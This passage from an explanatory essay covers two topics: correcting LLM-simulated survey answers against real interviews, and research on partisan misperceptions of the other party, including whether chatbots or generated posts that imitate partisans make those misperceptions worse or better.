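Suppose the county interviews 400 randomly chosen residents about the compromise. If 56% accept it, but only 34% of the simulated versions of the same people do, the correction adds 22 points to the simulated result. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number of interviews, however many residents the model simulates. If simulated and real answers have a correlation of r, and the simulated answers get the best possible weight, n interviews give about as much precision as n / (1 − r²) interviews would without the simulation. The 400 interviews are then equivalent to 533 if the correlation is 0.5, and to 417 if it is 0.2. A good simulation can therefore make a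 survey more precise, but the county still needs the interviews.

A correction for one question may not work for another. In the Korean data, simulated agreement among somewhat conservative respondents was 32 points too high on dismissal rules, 65 points too low on the retirement age and almost exactly right on incomes. Lee and colleagues also fitted a regression to the real answers. It came closer than the simulation in 27 of the 30 group results compared, with an average error of 13 points instead of 31. But the regression was fitted to the same answers it predicted, so this doesn't show how well it would forecast answers to a new question.

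*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites several ways to improve simulations, including further training on survey data and basing each simulated person on an interview with a real one. It also cites evidence that models are better at describing the spread of opinion in a group than at role-playing its members. Asking a model what share of residents are moderates may therefore work better than asking it to play 500 residents. Another method it cites, a statistical one that uses no language model, matched the best simulated respondents, so a simulation should at least beat a simple method before anyone relies on it.

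### What partisans already get wrong

Campaigns and newsrooms can check a simulation against a survey, but most people who read political posts have no survey to compare them with, and many already have a distorted picture of the other party. Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked 1,000 Americans what share of each party's supporters belonged to groups associated with that party.

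| Group | Average estimate | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats who are gay, lesbian or bisexual | 32% | 6% |
| Democrats in a labour union | 39% | 11% |
| Republicans earning over $250,000 a year | 38% | 2% |
| Republicans who are evangelical Christians | 42% | 34% |

Across eight such groups, people overestimated the true share by 342% on average. Much of this figure comes from high earners, because their true share is so small. Without them, the average is 157%. People made larger errors about the opposing party than about their own, and those who followed political news most closely usually made the largest errors. In a separate experiment, offering people money for accurate answers did not reduce the errors, which suggests people were not just expressing dislike of a party.

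Surveys about opinions found a similar pattern. *The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019) surveyed 2,100 Americans just after the 2018 midterm elections. Democrats and Republicans thought 55% of their opponents held extreme views, but about 30% did. For example, Republicans guessed that 52% of Democrats agreed that "most police are bad people", but only 15% did (CNN, 2019). The estimates depend on which statements the researchers chose. More in Common, which ran the survey, explains that "extreme" meant extreme in the eyes of the other party, not by an objective standard.

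Another study suggests that people's main mistake is seeing each party as more uniform than it is. The Annenberg School for Communication's *New Study Reveals Democrats and Republicans Vastly Underestimate the Diversity* describes a survey of more than 9,400 people by Nicholas Dias, Jacob Pearl and Yphtach Lelkes. Participants placed 20 imagined Democrats, 20 imagined Republicans or both on a scale from 0 to 10 for issues such as abortion. They underestimated the diversity of opinion in both parties by more than a factor of two, but did not significantly exaggerate how extreme the average member was.

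These findings can be partly reconciled. Suppose Democrats average 3 on such a scale, with a standard deviation of 3, and opinions roughly follow a bell curve. About 75% of them are below the midpoint. Someone who knows the average but thinks the standard deviation is 1.5 will estimate that 91% are. Underestimating diversity can therefore make a majority view seem almost universal. It can't explain the answers about the police, though, because it would normally make a view held by 15% seem rarer. Republicans must also have misjudged where Democrats stood on that question.

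### Would stereotyped posts widen the error?

Generated posts could make these misperceptions worse if readers treated the posts as typical of the other party. Readers who repeatedly saw the same slogans might conclude that the party's supporters are more extreme or more alike than they are, and come to dislike them more. Experiments partly support the link between misperception and dislike. When Ahler and Sood told partisans what share of the other party various groups actually make up, the partisans saw its supporters as less extreme and felt less distant from them.

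It is much less certain that readers would draw the wrong conclusion from generated posts. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), real users' comments opposing an organisation lowered people's donations by 7.2% and changed their view of the organisation and related issues. But the researchers deliberately used human comments, and the reported effects don't include beliefs about what the other party's supporters think.

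In the closest test of exaggerated AI partisans, talking to them made people's beliefs about the other party more accurate, the opposite of what the argument predicts. Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, had 500 Democrats and Republicans talk for ten minutes about environmental policy with GPT-4o, which played a typical member of the other party. On a five-point scale of support for environmentally friendly consumption, real Republicans averaged 3.73 and real Democrats 4.15. The chatbots' positions were 3.08 for the Republican and 4.58 for the Democrat, more than three times as far apart. Even so, participants' estimates of the other party became 0.39 points more accurate.

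This is because Democrats had started with an even more distorted view of Republicans than the chatbot presented. Someone who guesses 2.3 for Republicans and moves halfway towards the chatbot's 3.1 ends at 2.7, which is closer to the true 3.7, while someone who starts at 3.6 ends at 3.35, which is further away. A caricature can therefore make readers' beliefs more accurate if they were even less accurate than the caricature to begin with, but otherwise it can mislead them. Republicans, who began with more accurate beliefs about Democrats, improved less.

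This part of the research had no control group, so some of the improvement may come from answering the same questions twice. In other experiments in the paper, which had control groups, talking to a Republican chatbot made Democrats feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect faded within a week. The chatbots were also polite and often contradicted stereotypes, so a feed of angry slogans might have a very different effect.

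In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed an issue with GPT-4.1, which played a member of their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with talking to a chatbot from their own party that agreed, talking to one from the other party that agreed reduced the perceived gap between the parties on the issue by 9.6 points, from an initial average of 49.5. A chatbot from the other party that fitted the stereotype by disagreeing did not widen the gap. The published results imply a reduction of about 0.9 points, which is within the range of chance. Most of the experiment's effects had disappeared a month later.

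In a preliminary experiment, described in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) had people and models choose and revise statements on a divisive topic over eight rounds. Groups that were half human and half AI ended up less polarized than groups of people alone. The experiment measured participants' opinions but not their beliefs about opponents.

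None of these experiments showed people a stream of stereotyped posts that seemed to come from many members of the other party. To test the argument, researchers could show some people 30 real posts by Republicans and others 30 generated imitations, then ask both groups to place 20 Republicans on a scale, as Dias and colleagues did. This would test whether repeated stereotypes make a party seem more uniform, which can't be tested through a conversation with a single chatbot.

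Any such effect would also depend on how many generated posts people see. If 48% of human posts and 8% of generated posts are neutral, a feed with 5% generated posts is still 46% neutral. At the same rates, a small local discussion in which a fake campaign supplies half the comments is only 28% neutral.
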